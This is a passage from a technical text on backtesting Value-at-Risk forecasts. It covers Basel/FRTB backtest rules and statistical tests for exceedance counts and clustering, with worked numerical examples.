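The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring a faulty model back to the 1% standard. Five exceedances in 250 days is a rate of 2%. For normal returns, the 1% quantile is 1.13 times the 2% quantile, and 1.70 is 1.13 times 1.50. Ten exceedances is a rate of 4%, which requires a factor of 1.33, again the ratio of the increased multiplier to 1.50. The Committee writes that concern about fat tails was important in choosing the increments, but they include almost no allowance for fat tails. If returns follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the 1% quantile is 1.20 times the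 2% quantile.

The next table gives the probability of each zone for the three forecasts. Its last row multiplies each forecaster's volatility by the average multiplier. For normal returns, VaR and ES are proportional to volatility, so this row shows the relative capital each forecaster would hold.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 89.2% | 10.5% | 99.99% |
| Amber | 10.8% | 63.3% | 0.01% |
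| Red | 0.03% | 26.2% | Practically 0 |
| Average multiplier | 1.53 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Multiplier × volatility | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.88 |

B understates volatility by a fifth but still falls in the green zone in about one year in ten. C almost always passes, though Kupiec's two-sided test would reject it in most years. The supervisor has little reason to object to C, because it makes the bank hold 23% more capital than A would.

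The multiplier removes most, but not all, of what a bank gains by using B. To offset a volatility that is 20% too low, the multiplier would have to rise by 25%. On average B's is only 20% higher than A's, so a bank using B holds about 4% less capital than one using A. The supervisor's power to disallow a model therefore deters understatement more than the multiplier does, and B would risk being disallowed in the quarter of years when it is in the red zone.

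### What banks must test now

The Committee's current framework is called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). A bank that uses its own models under this framework must base capital on expected shortfall for all risk factors with enough price data, according to the Basel Committee. The backtests still use VaR. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (chapter MAR32) requires them at two levels:

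- For the whole bank, the 1% VaR over one day determines the traffic-light zone.
- For each trading desk, the bank counts exceedances of the 1% and the 2.5% VaR. A desk with more than 12 of the first or more than 30 of the second in twelve months must switch to the standardised approach, which sets capital by a formula fixed by the regulator.

The backtest uses a one-day horizon, even though the capital requirement covers longer periods, because a trading portfolio changes too much over several days for a meaningful comparison with the original forecast.

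The desk limits are loose. In the running example, a desk that used B would break the 1% limit in only about 5% of years. The Committee's table implies that a desk whose reported 1% VaR is really its 5% VaR would stay within that limit in 52% of years. If returns are normal, such a desk understates its volatility by 29%.

The bank must compare VaR with two versions of each day's profit and loss. Hypothetical profit and loss is the change in value of the previous evening's positions when revalued at that day's prices. Actual profit and loss also includes the day's trading. Both exclude fees and commissions.

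VaR describes the risk of a fixed portfolio, so hypothetical profit and loss is the fair test of the calculation. If traders take large positions during the day and close them by evening, only actual profit and loss reflects that risk. Fee income is excluded because it is steady and could hide losses that the model failed to predict.

The bank counts exceedances separately for the two versions and reports the larger count, which makes the test stricter than the binomial table suggests. If the VaR were right for both and the two counts were independent, A would leave the green zone in 20% of years instead of 10.8%. The two versions usually move together, so the true figure lies between these and is probably nearer 10.8%.

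A day with a missing VaR or profit figure counts as an exceedance, so missing data cannot improve a bank's record. But the supervisor may allow the bank to disregard an exceedance caused by a risk factor with too few observed prices if the separate capital for that factor exceeds the whole loss. For example, if a desk has a VaR of €1 million and loses €1.5 million, separate capital of €0.8 million is not enough, although it would cover the €0.5 million excess over VaR.

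Desks must also pass a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the hypothetical profit or loss with the one that the risk model's own pricing produces for the same day. Over 250 days, the rank correlation between the two must exceed 0.80, and their cumulative distributions must differ by less than 0.09 at every point. A desk is rated red, and must use the standardised approach, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the largest difference is above 0.12. The test checks whether the model values positions correctly, not whether it forecasts their risk.

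### Where the rules apply in late 2026

Canada and Japan have adopted the new framework, but the largest trading centres have not fully done so. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, gives the position in three of them:

| | Start date | Main departures or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 January 2027 | Three years of relief, to the end of 2029 |
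| UK | 2027 for the standardised approach, 2028 for internal models | Models start a year later |
| US | None given | New proposal on 19 March 2026 |

During the EU's relief period, the attribution test is used only for monitoring. According to the Commission, this is because desks have failed the test for reasons not necessarily linked to faults in their models. A bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new framework can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The Commission's explanatory memorandum lists no change to the exceedance limits.

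Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes the measure as a delay. It does delay the effect on capital, but the framework itself still takes effect in January 2027. The European Parliament and EU governments had up to six months from the act's adoption to veto it, but a veto would remove only the relief, so the new rules would apply in full. More changes may follow. Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* that the European Banking Authority discussed possible changes to the attribution test at a workshop in October.

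These backtests may only ever apply to a few desks. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that BMO and UBS, two banks already under the new rules, chose the standardised approach. In *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, Wilkes (2026) interviews risk managers who expect a reform inspired by the US proposal to increase the use of internal models only slightly.

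### Testing several levels at once

Capital now depends on ES, which averages over the whole tail, but the bank-wide backtest tests only one point in it. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, propose testing VaR at several levels together. They start from an approximation by Emmer and colleagues, which takes the 2.5% ES as the average of four VaRs, at the 2.5%, 1.875%, 1.25% and 0.625% levels. For A this average is −2.19%, while the exact ES is −2.34%. If all four VaRs are right, the ES is probably close to right too, so the test is an indirect backtest of ES.

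Each day falls into one of five categories, according to how many of the four VaRs the return breaches. If the forecasts are right, a day has a 97.5% chance of breaching none and a 0.625% chance of falling into each of the other categories. The counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures how far they are from their expected values:

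S = sum over categories of (observed − expected)² / expected

The table works this out for a year that would be typical under B.

| VaRs breached | Expected days | Observed days | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243.75 | 235 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 6 | 12.6 |

The total is 16.9, well above the 5% critical value of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom. Three quarters of it comes from the six days on which the return breached even the lowest VaR.

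The extra levels help most when a model has the right number of exceedances but the wrong tail. An example is the earlier normal forecast with the correct variance for returns that follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom. Returns fall below its 2.5% VaR on 2.7% of days, a difference too small to detect in any realistic sample. But they fall below its 0.625% VaR on 1.1% of days, almost twice as often as they should.

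With only 1.56 days expected in most categories, the chi-squared approximation is again doubtful. Kratz and colleagues compare Pearson's test with two alternatives. The Nass test adjusts the approximation for small expected counts, which in this example raises the critical value from 9.49 to about 10.3. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the exceedances would fit better if the forecast distribution were shifted by a constant and stretched by a factor. The estimated shift and factor also indicate how to correct the forecast. For B, the true factor is 1.25.

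In simulations by Kratz and colleagues, multinomial tests with four or more levels were much more powerful than a count at one level. The likelihood-ratio test was very powerful but rejected correct models slightly too often in small samples. The Nass test kept its false-alarm rate close to the nominal one regardless of the number of levels, so it seems the safer choice for a single year of data. Kratz and colleagues also turn the multinomial test into a traffic light, which a supervisor could adopt by asking banks only for VaR forecasts at a few more levels.

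### Who should bear the burden of proof?

All these tests start from the hypothesis that the VaR is right and pass the bank unless the data contradict it. A weak test therefore favours the bank, as in B's green years. Fissler and colleagues compared testing one model against another to drug approval, and their comparison suggests reversing the hypothesis here too. The supervisor would assume that the model is bad and pass the bank only if its record contradicted that.

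The supervisor must first decide what true exceedance rate counts as bad, say 3% or more. At a rate of 3%, the probability of at most two exceedances in 250 days is 1.9%, and the probability of at most three is 5.7%. A test at the 5% level would therefore pass only banks with two exceedances or fewer.

| Probability of passing in one year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green zone (at most 4) | 89% | 10.5% | 99.99% |
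| Reversed hypothesis (at most 2) | 54% | 1.4% | 99% |

B almost never passes the reversed test, but a perfect model fails it in nearly half of all years. A bank with a perfect model would have to overstate its volatility by about 17% to pass in 95% of years, so the rule would encourage banks to report forecasts like C.

With 1,000 days the conflict nearly disappears. The limit is 20 exceedances, and A stays within it in 99.9% of samples and B in 2%. But four years is a long time to wait to judge a model that may be understating risk now, and Campbell objects to even two years of data for the same reason. A supervisor could keep the traffic light as a yearly alarm and require the stricter proof only over four years.

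## Testing whether exceedances cluster or could have been predicted

Suppose a bank records ten exceedances of its 1% VaR in 1,000 days, the expected number, but all ten occur in one month of a market crisis. Kupiec's statistic is zero, so the count gives no reason to reject the forecasts. Yet in that month the bank lost more than its VaR on about half the trading days. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, warn that large losses in rapid succession are more likely to end in bankruptcy.

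Clusters of exceedances usually mean that the VaR reacts too slowly to changes in volatility. If daily volatility jumps from 1% to 3% and the VaR stays at −2.33%, the return falls below it on 22% of days. Historical simulation often produces too few exceedances after markets calm down, because returns from the crisis remain in its window and keep the VaR too far below zero. The total number of exceedances can then be right even though there were too many during the crisis and too few after it.

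### Independence and conditional coverage

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, built the framework that most later tests use. To unconditional coverage, which concerns only the overall exceedance rate, it adds two properties of a VaR forecast at level a:

- Independence: past exceedances do not change the probability of another one.
- Conditional coverage: given everything known the day before, the probability of an exceedance is a on every day.

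Conditional coverage implies both independence and unconditional coverage. In the example, the bank's forecasts have unconditional coverage but lack independence, because an exceedance made another within days far more likely.

### The Markov test

Christoffersen's test checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one. Suppose a bank has seven exceedances in 250 days, and three of them come the day after another. The 250 days contain 249 pairs of consecutive days:

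| | No exceedance today | Exceedance today |
|---|---|---|
| No exceedance yesterday | 238 | 4 |
| Exceedance yesterday | 4 | 3 |

The exceedance rate is 4/242, or 1.7%, after a quiet day and 3/7, or 43%, after an exceedance. Under independence, both rates would equal the overall rate of 7/249, or 2.8%. The test compares the log-likelihood of the data with two separate rates and with one common rate:

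- Two rates: 238 log(238/242) + 4 log(4/242) + 4 log(4/7) + 3 log(3/7) = −25.2
- One rate: 242 log(242/249) + 7 log(7/249) = −31.9

Twice the difference is 13.5, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84, which is the same as for Kupiec's test. Adding the coverage statistic of 5.5 gives a joint test of conditional coverage. The total is 19.0, and the 5% critical value with two degrees of freedom is 5.99.

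The Markov test compares each day only with the day before. Suppose the seven exceedances instead fall on every second day from day 100 to day 112. The bank's losses then exceed its VaR on seven days out of thirteen, but never on two days in a row. The independence statistic is only 0.4, the same as if the seven exceedances were spread evenly over the year.

If a bank has two, three or four exceedances in 250 days, one pair on consecutive days is also enough for the test to reject at the 5% level. A correct 1% VaR produces such a pair by chance in about one year in 40.

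The Ljung-Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, covers longer gaps. With five lags, the statistic is

LB = n (n + 2) × [ρ₁²/(n − 1) + ρ₂²/(n − 2) + … + ρ₅²/(n − 5)]

where ρₖ is the correlation between the exceedance indicator (1 on exceedance days, 0 otherwise) and its value k days earlier. For the exceedances on every second day, it is about 313, against a critical value of 11.07.

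Małecka (2021), in *Industry Standard and Econometric Standard*, compared the two tests on simulated returns with changing volatility and a constant VaR. For the 2.5% VaR with moderate clustering and 1,000 days, the Ljung-Box test detected the clustering in 95% of samples and the Markov test in 71%, even though the Markov test had the higher false-alarm rate (13% against 5%). The comparison is less reliable for the 1% VaR because the Ljung-Box test rejected correct forecasts in 10% of 1,000-day samples instead of 5%. The tests also disagreed on S&P 500 forecasts from 2008 to 2011, where the Markov test did not reject filtered historical simulation based on a GARCH model (p = 0.33) but the Ljung-Box test did (p < 0.001).

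### Gaps between exceedances

Christoffersen and Pelletier test the number of days between exceedances. If the VaR is correct, this gap follows a geometric distribution. It is d days with probability (1 − a)^(d−1) × a and averages 1/a days, or 100 days for a 1% VaR. The hazard is the probability of an exceedance today given how long ago the last one occurred, and for a correct VaR it is always a. Clustering produces many short gaps and a few very long ones, so the hazard is high just after an exceedance and then falls.

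The test fits a Weibull distribution to the gaps between exceedances, with a hazard proportional to D^(b−1) after D days. The hazard is constant if b = 1 and falls with D if b is below 1, so a likelihood-ratio test of b = 1 tests independence.

The Weibull distribution treats time as continuous, although gaps are whole numbers of days. Haas, in *Improved duration-based backtesting of value-at-risk*, replaced it with a discrete counterpart. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, use another discrete version, the geometric test. It lets the hazard d days after an exceedance be

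c × d^(−k)

For example, if c = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the probability of another exceedance is 10% on the next day, 2% after 25 days and 1% after 100 days. Independence means k = 0, and conditional coverage also requires c = a.

The stretches before the first exceedance and after the last one are incomplete gaps. The evaluator knows only their minimum length, so the likelihood uses the probability of a gap at least that long. Leaving these gaps out would discard most of the evidence against independence for the bank with exceedances on every second day. Its six complete gaps each last two days, and its incomplete gaps last 100 and 138 days. With all eight included, the geometric test's independence statistic is above 20.

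### The dynamic quantile test

Independent exceedances at the right rate do not guarantee conditional coverage. Suppose a forecaster ignores the market and each day independently announces a VaR of +100% with probability 1% and −100% otherwise. The return falls below the forecast on 1% of days, independently over time, so tests that use only the dates of exceedances cannot detect the problem. But anyone who sees the day's forecast knows whether an exceedance will follow.

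Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli proposed a test in 2004 that can detect this. The evaluator subtracts a from the exceedance indicator, so that it averages zero under a correct VaR, and regresses the result on variables known the day before. The usual choice is a constant, the indicator's values on the previous four days and the VaR forecast itself. If the forecasts have conditional coverage, all the true coefficients are zero. With h for the column of centred indicators and X for the matrix of regressors, the statistic is

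DQ = h′X (X′X)⁻¹ X′h / (a (1 − a))

The test statistic is the sum of the squared fitted values divided by the variance of the indicator. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are regressors, including the constant.

For the exceedances on every second day, a regression on a constant and two lags gives a DQ statistic of about 508, compared with a critical value of 7.81. Nearly all of the statistic comes from the seven days that fell two days after an exceedance, because six of them were also exceedances.

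The chi-squared approximation is poor when exceedances are rare. With a correct 1% VaR, about 9% of one-year samples contain two exceedances no more than four days apart. One such pair nearly always makes the version with four lags reject at the nominal 5% level.

Because the indicator takes only two values, Berkowitz and colleagues use a logit model instead of a linear regression, which keeps the fitted probability between 0 and 1. Their regressors are the previous day's indicator and the VaR forecast. They then use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether both coefficients are zero and the fitted probability equals a.

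Another test regresses the return on the VaR forecast, using quantile regression at level a. If the forecast is right, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A VaR that is always 20% too close to zero would give a slope of 1.25, so the estimated coefficients also show how to correct the forecast.

The results of all these regressions depend on the variables chosen. The uninformed forecaster from the first section issues a constant VaR while the mean return changes at random from day to day, yet the exceedances are independent and occur at the correct rate. A regression on lagged exceedances and the constant VaR therefore can't detect the flaw in the forecast; only one that includes a variable related to the day's mean could.

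### Simulated critical values

If the VaR is correct, exceedances are independent draws with a known probability a. An evaluator can therefore simulate the distribution of a test statistic for the actual sample length instead of relying on the chi-squared approximation:

1. Draw n days at random, each an exceedance with probability a, and compute the statistic.
2. Repeat this many times, for example 9,999.
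3. The p-value is the share of all 10,000 statistics, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

Chi-squared critical values can be very inaccurate in short samples. Berkowitz and colleagues used them at the 10% level to test a correct 1% VaR. With 250 days, the geometric test rejected it in 53% of samples, the Markov test in 5% and the logit version of the dynamic quantile test in 4.6%. With 1,000 days, the geometric test's rejection rate fell to 12%.

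With so few exceedances, many simulated statistics equal the one from the real data. Berkowitz and colleagues break these ties at random, using Jean-Marie Dufour's method, so the test has exactly the intended false-alarm rate. But two evaluators with the same data can get different p-values, so they should report either the random seed or the p-value with all ties counted against rejection.

A test that uses the VaR forecast as a regressor needs simulated forecasts as well as simulated exceedances. Berkowitz and colleagues generated the forecasts with a GARCH model, independently of the exceedances.

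### A comparison on trading-desk data

Berkowitz and colleagues obtained daily profits and losses for four business lines at a large international bank, with 623 to 873 days for each. The bank computed its 1% VaR by historical simulation. The researchers fitted a GARCH model with t-distributed shocks to each business line and used the four models to simulate 10,000 samples at each of several lengths. In every sample, they forecast VaR by historical simulation from the last 250 days. These forecasts are wrong because historical simulation responds too slowly to changes in volatility.

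The table shows how often each test rejected these forecasts, averaged over the four business lines. The tests used simulated critical values at the 10% level, so a test that could not detect the problem would reject in about 10% of samples.

| Test | 1% VaR, 250 days | 1% VaR, 500 days | 1% VaR, 1,000 days | 5% VaR, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec (count only) | 15% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
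| Markov | 18% | 16% | 14% | 22% |
| Weibull | 13% | 14% | 18% | 33% |
| Ljung-Box, five lags | 23% | 30% | 36% | 55% |
| Geometric | 31% | 28% | 33% | 59% |
| Dynamic quantile (logit) | 42% | 41% | 56% | 66% |

For the 1% VaR, the dynamic quantile test had the highest power for every business line and sample length. For the 5% VaR, the geometric test had higher power in two of the four business lines once the samples were long enough. Kupiec's test lost power as the samples grew, because historical simulation gets the long-run exceedance rate nearly right.

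The third business line shows why the VaR forecast is a useful regressor. Its losses raise volatility less than its gains do, so one exceedance does little to predict the next. With 1,000 days of data, the dynamic quantile test rejected the 1% VaR in 53% of samples, while no other test rejected it in more than 15%.

The one-year figures exclude samples in which a test could not be computed, usually because there were too few exceedances. For a correct 1% VaR, the Weibull test was computable in 69% of one-year samples, the geometric test in 71% and the dynamic quantile test in 92%. A supervisor would therefore detect fewer faulty models than the first column suggests.

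It was less clear which test performed best on the bank's own forecasts. The first two business lines passed all the tests that used only their own data, but the second failed when the regression included the VaR forecasts of all four lines (p = 0.04). The third had one exceedance where six were expected, and failed several tests because its forecasts were too cautious. The fourth had only four exceedances, but the Ljung-Box test (p = 0.009) and the geometric test (p = 0.06) indicated that they clustered. The dynamic quantile test, which had done best in the simulations, did not reject this line's forecasts (p = 0.18). But with about ten tests per line at the 10% level, some rejections could be due to chance.

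### Why other studies prefer other tests

Røynstrand, Nordbø and Strat ranked the tests differently in their Norwegian master's thesis, *Evaluating power of Value-at-Risk backtests*. They found that the geometric test of conditional coverage performed best, and that the common implementation of the dynamic quantile test rejected correct forecasts too often. They also concluded that 250 days are too few for satisfactory power.

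The two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest. The dynamic quantile test that ranked best on the desk data was a logit with one lag and simulated critical values. With chi-squared critical values, it rejected correct forecasts too rarely. The linear version with four lags rejects them too often, as the 9% calculation shows. An evaluator who uses software for the dynamic quantile test should check which version it contains and replace its critical values with simulated ones.

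Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, propose a simpler measure of clustering. They square all the gaps, including the incomplete ones at both ends, and add them up. Evenly spaced exceedances give the smallest sum and clusters a large one. For the bank with exceedances on every second day, the sum is

100² + 138² + 6 × 2² = 29,068

If the seven exceedances were placed at random, the sum would average about 13,700 and would reach 29,068 in fewer than 1% of samples. The sum also depends on where the cluster lies. If the same thirteen days fell at the very start or end of the year, the sum would be about 56,000, because the quiet days would form one long gap instead of two shorter ones.

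Ziggel and colleagues designed the test partly for exceedance rates that change between calm and turbulent periods. In one simulation, the rates in the four quarters of the sample were 0%, 1.5%, 0.5% and 2%, averaging 1%. With 1,000 days and a 5% false-alarm rate, their test detected the changing rate in 23% of samples, compared with 9% for the Markov test and 5% for the Weibull test. With 2,500 days, their test detected it in 93% of samples.

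The closest competitor was a test from *Backtesting value-at-risk*, by Candelon, Colletaz and colleagues. It checks whether the moments of the gaps between exceedances, such as their average, match those of a geometric distribution, and it detected the drift in 20% and 82% of samples. Ziggel and colleagues left the geometric and dynamic quantile tests out of their simulations, so their results do not show that the new test beats the strongest alternatives.

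They also combine the count and the clustering measure into one test with adjustable weights. In an example with 1,000 days of 5% VaR forecasts, exceedances occurred 25% more often than they should have, and their rate drifted over time. The clustering measure alone detected the problem in 26% of samples, the count alone in 44%, and a combination with a weight of 0.6 on the count in 54%.

### Using the reported probability of each outcome

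An exceedance indicator shows only whether a return fell below the VaR, not how far below or above it was. Since 2013, US banks have had to report to their regulators, for each day, the probability u that the previous day's forecast distribution assigned to a result at least as bad as the one that occurred. If the forecast distributions are correct, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and is independent from day to day. The return falls below the 1% VaR exactly when u is below 0.01, and the same holds at other levels, so u is more informative than the exceedance indicator for any single level.

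Gordy and McNeil (2019), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, average the exceedance indicators over a range of levels, with weights that the evaluator chooses. With equal weights from 0.5% to 1.5%, each day's score is

- 0 if u is above 0.015
- (0.015 − u)/0.01 if u is between 0.005 and 0.015
- 1 if u is below 0.005

For correct forecasts, the score averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.091, and in long samples this test statistic is approximately standard normal:

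Z = √n × (average score − 0.01) / 0.091

For forecaster B, whose volatility forecasts are a fifth too low, the average score is 0.031, so Z is typically about 3.7 after 250 days. The same calculation with ordinary exceedances gives 3.4.

Testing a wider range of levels can make a bad forecast harder to detect. Gordy and McNeil simulated samples of 750 days from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and tested a normal forecast with the correct variance. That forecast is too cautious at levels above about 3% and not cautious enough below. With equal weights from 0.5% to 5%, the two errors nearly cancelled and the test rejected the forecast in only 6% of samples, whereas a simple count of exceedances at the 1% level rejected it in 34%. Tests that combine two different weightings can detect this pattern, and the best of them rejected the forecast in 58% of samples.

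Gordy and McNeil test for predictability by multiplying the centred score by functions of earlier values of u. The dynamic quantile test without the VaR regressor is the special case in which both the score and these functions are exceedance indicators. The function (2u − 1)⁴ is better for detecting neglected volatility. It is close to 1 after any extreme return and close to 0 after an ordinary one, so it treats large gains as evidence of turbulence, whereas exceedances ignore them. In simulations of 750 days where the forecasts had the right long-run distribution but neglected changes in volatility, a test with four lags of this function rejected the forecasts in 33% of samples, against 11% for the test without lags. The test with four lags rejected correct forecasts in 6.7% of samples, slightly more than the intended 5%, while tests with lagged exceedances rejected them much too often.

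Gordy and McNeil applied the tests to ten trading portfolios at US banks from 2014 to 2016. One portfolio passed every test of the long-run distribution and every test with lagged exceedances, but failed every version with lags of (2u − 1)⁴ at the 5% level. Another had no exceedance of its 1% VaR in 750 days, so the test with lagged exceedances could not be computed, but the tests without lags rejected its forecasts as too cautious.

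These tests depend on accurately reported probabilities. In a few extreme cases, the reported probability implied the worst possible loss even though the actual loss was smaller than the VaR. Gordy and McNeil removed such values, but keeping them did not change the conclusions. They also advise against choosing the weights for power alone. Tests that put their weight far out in the tail are often best at detecting bad models, but their results may depend on one or two days.

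### Errors in the estimated VaR

All the null distributions above assume that the forecaster knows the true VaR. In practice, forecasters have to estimate it, and estimation error can lead a test to reject a correct model.

Suppose returns are normal with mean zero, and a forecaster estimates the volatility once from 250 days and uses it for the next 1,000. The true exceedance rate of the resulting 1% VaR then has a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points across forecasters. This raises the variance of the number of exceedances from 9.9 to about 18, so Kupiec's test at the 5% level rejects in roughly 15% of samples.

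Re-estimating the VaR every day reduces this problem but can create apparent clustering. Consecutive 250-day windows share 249 returns, so an estimate that is too close to zero tends to stay that way for months. For example, if returns are independent and the VaR is the third-lowest of the last 250, the probability that the next return falls below it averages 3/251, or 1.2%, but varies across windows with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Exceedances are more frequent when the estimated VaR is close to zero, and a dynamic quantile test can detect this even when volatility is constant. Some of that test's power against historical simulation in the desk-level study may come from this estimation error.

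Simulating independent exceedances corrects for small samples but not for estimation error, because it still assumes that the VaR is known exactly. A bank testing its own model can correct for both if the fitted model is approximately right. It can simulate return histories from that model, re-estimate the VaR on each rolling window, compute the test statistic for each history and take critical values from the resulting distribution.

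Gordy and McNeil note that an outside regulator generally cannot make such corrections, because doing so requires knowing the bank's model and estimation method. They therefore hold banks to the standard of a perfectly estimated model. This standard is reasonable for testing whether the reported VaR was reliable, since estimation error exposes the bank to real losses, but it is too strict for testing whether the bank chose the right type of model.

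### An order of tests for 250, 500 and 1,000 days

The table suggests an order for running the tests on VaR forecasts at the 1% and 5% levels. All the tests use simulated or exact critical values.

| Days | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Exact count, 1% VaR | Dynamic quantile test, 5% VaR | None |
| 500 | Exact count, 1% VaR | Dynamic quantile test, 1% VaR | Geometric test, 5% VaR |
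| 1,000 | Exact count, 1% VaR | Dynamic quantile test, 1% VaR | Geometric test, 5% VaR |

With 250 days, the 1% VaR produces too few exceedances for a useful test of clustering. A correct 5% VaR produces about twelve, and the dynamic quantile test could be computed in almost every sample in the desk-level study. But the test detected the faulty forecasts in only 48% of one-year samples on average, so a pass is weak evidence that the forecasts are sound. The evaluator should also check the dates of the exceedances, because three in one week need an explanation whatever the p-value.

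With 500 days, the evaluator can test the 1% VaR directly, but power is still only about 40%. Adding the geometric test on the 5% VaR helps because it detects clusters with gaps of any length, while the logit version of the dynamic quantile test looks back only one day. With 1,000 days, both tests have a more than 50% chance of detecting forecasts like those in the desk-level study. An evaluator who suspects a slow drift between calm and turbulent years can use the sum of squared gaps as the third test instead.

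If the bank reports daily probabilities, the test with lags of (2u − 1)⁴ can replace the dynamic quantile test at 500 and 1,000 days. The evaluator should choose the tests before seeing the exceedances and divide the false-alarm rate among them. With three tests, rejecting the forecasts only when at least one p-value is below about 1.7% keeps the overall rate at or below 5%.

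## When likelihood, quantile loss and backtests disagree

Forecast A is exactly right, but several of the criteria described so far do not rank it first. The table shows the results for the running example, with the criteria grouped by how they rank the three forecasts. Losses are expected values, with returns in percent.

| Order, best first | Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | QLIKE | 1.000 | 1.116 | 1.086 |
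| A, C, B | Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | 1.419 | 1.477 | 1.462 |
| A, C, B | Conditional likelihood | 0.0060 | 0.0105 | 0.0092 |
| A, C, B | Censored likelihood | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.221 |
| A, C, B | 1% quantile loss | 0.0267 | 0.0308 | 0.0296 |
| A, C, B | Joint VaR–ES loss (AL) | 1.990 | 2.213 | 2.102 |
| A, C, B | Kupiec's test, rejections after 250 days | 9.5% | 67% | 63% |
| A, B, C | Squared error | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.32 |
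| A, B, C | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.0203 | 0.0206 | 0.0212 |
| B, A, C | Squared error on standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| C, A, B | Proportional squared error | 2.00 | 5.20 | 0.95 |
| C, A, B | Weighted likelihood | 0.156 | 0.206 | 0.127 |
| C, A, B | Lopez's magnitude loss | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| C, A, B | Firm's loss, c = 0.001 | 0.0044 | 0.0104 | 0.0032 |
| C, A, B | Basel green zone, share of years | 89% | 10.5% | 99.99% |

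Criteria can disagree because they have different targets. The criteria in the last six rows have targets other than the true variance, quantile or distribution, so they do not rank A first. For example, proportional squared error is smallest when the forecast is three times the true variance, and the green zone requires only that there be few exceedances.

Criteria with the same target can also weight errors differently. A ranks first in all of the first nine rows, but the order of B and C, which err in opposite directions, varies. In discussing their joint VaR–ES results, Du and colleagues also warn that a ranking under one consistent loss need not hold under another.

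Sampling noise adds conflicts that do not appear in expected values. In a year of 250 days, B has a lower average 1% quantile loss than A about 12% of the time, but a lower average NLL less than 1% of the time. So in roughly one year in nine, the correct forecast, A, has the lower NLL while B, which understates risk, has the lower quantile loss. The NLL ranking of B and C is even less stable. C has the lower expected NLL, but B has the lower average NLL in 37% of years.

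### A conflict that may come from the arithmetic

When González-Rivera and colleagues compared 15 volatility models, the stochastic volatility model, in which volatility has random shocks of its own, ranked first on VaR loss and last on likelihood. They estimated each model on 6,648 days of S&P 500 returns, forecast the next 999 days up to November 2000, and assumed normal returns to compute the 5% VaR.

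| Model | 5% quantile loss | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility | 1.041 | 2.632 |
| Best of the other 14 | 1.509 | 1.581 |
| GARCH | 1.807 | 1.602 |
| Worst of the other 14 | 1.880 | 1.639 |

González-Rivera and colleagues explain this by noting that NLL covers the whole distribution, while VaR loss concentrates on the tail, where they think the extra shock makes the model more flexible.

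The size of the losses suggests another explanation. If returns are normal and the volatility forecast is correct, NLL is 1.419 plus the natural logarithm of the volatility, so GARCH's NLL of 1.602 implies a daily volatility of about 1.2%. The 5% quantile loss should then be about 0.103 × 1.2 = 0.12. The published values for the other 14 models are 12 to 15 times as large.

A change of units could explain the size of the losses, but not why the stochastic volatility model's loss is 42% below GARCH's. In Holzmann and Eulert's simulation, a forecaster who knew each day's exact variance had a loss just 15% below that of one who knew only the long-run distribution, at this quantile level.

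The numbers do fit a loss that puts a weight of 0.95, instead of 0.05, on days when the return is above the VaR. With a volatility of 1.2%, a correct forecast would have an expected loss of 1.90. This loss mostly measures how far the VaR lies below zero, so forecasts that understate risk score better.

The stochastic volatility model's NLL also suggests that the weight in the quantile loss was misplaced. A forecast of about 0.47 times the true volatility would produce the model's NLL of 2.63. With the misplaced weight, that forecast's quantile loss would be about 1.03, close to the published 1.041. With the correct weight, it would be about 0.20, compared with 0.12 for an accurate forecast, so the model would rank last on both NLL and quantile loss. It also ranked last on the study's other two losses, which measure an investor's utility and errors in option prices.

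This error is inferred from the published table and has not been confirmed. The formula printed in the paper has the weights the right way round, and only rerunning the calculations could show whether the code did too. If the inference is right, RiskMetrics' poor result on VaR loss also means little, because it would show only that RiskMetrics forecast relatively high volatility on average.

### Splitting a loss into three parts

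When the arithmetic is sound, an evaluator can look for the source of a conflict by splitting each forecast's average loss. The split builds on a regression that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969:

outcome = intercept + slope × forecast + error

The Mincer–Zarnowitz test regresses the outcome on the forecast and checks jointly whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, as they are if the forecasts are calibrated. The outcome is the volatility proxy for variance forecasts and the return for VaR forecasts, where the evaluator uses quantile regression at the VaR level, as in one of the backtests described earlier.

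The fitted values of this regression are recalibrated forecasts. They contain no information beyond the original forecasts but correct their average level and their scale. The evaluator then computes three average losses:

- S, for the forecasts as issued
- S_C, for the recalibrated forecasts
- S_R, for the best constant forecast

These give the decomposition

S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

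where miscalibration is S − S_C, discrimination is S_R − S_C and uncertainty is S_R. Miscalibration is the loss that recalibration would remove. Discrimination is the gain from telling riskier days from calmer ones. Uncertainty is the same for every forecaster.

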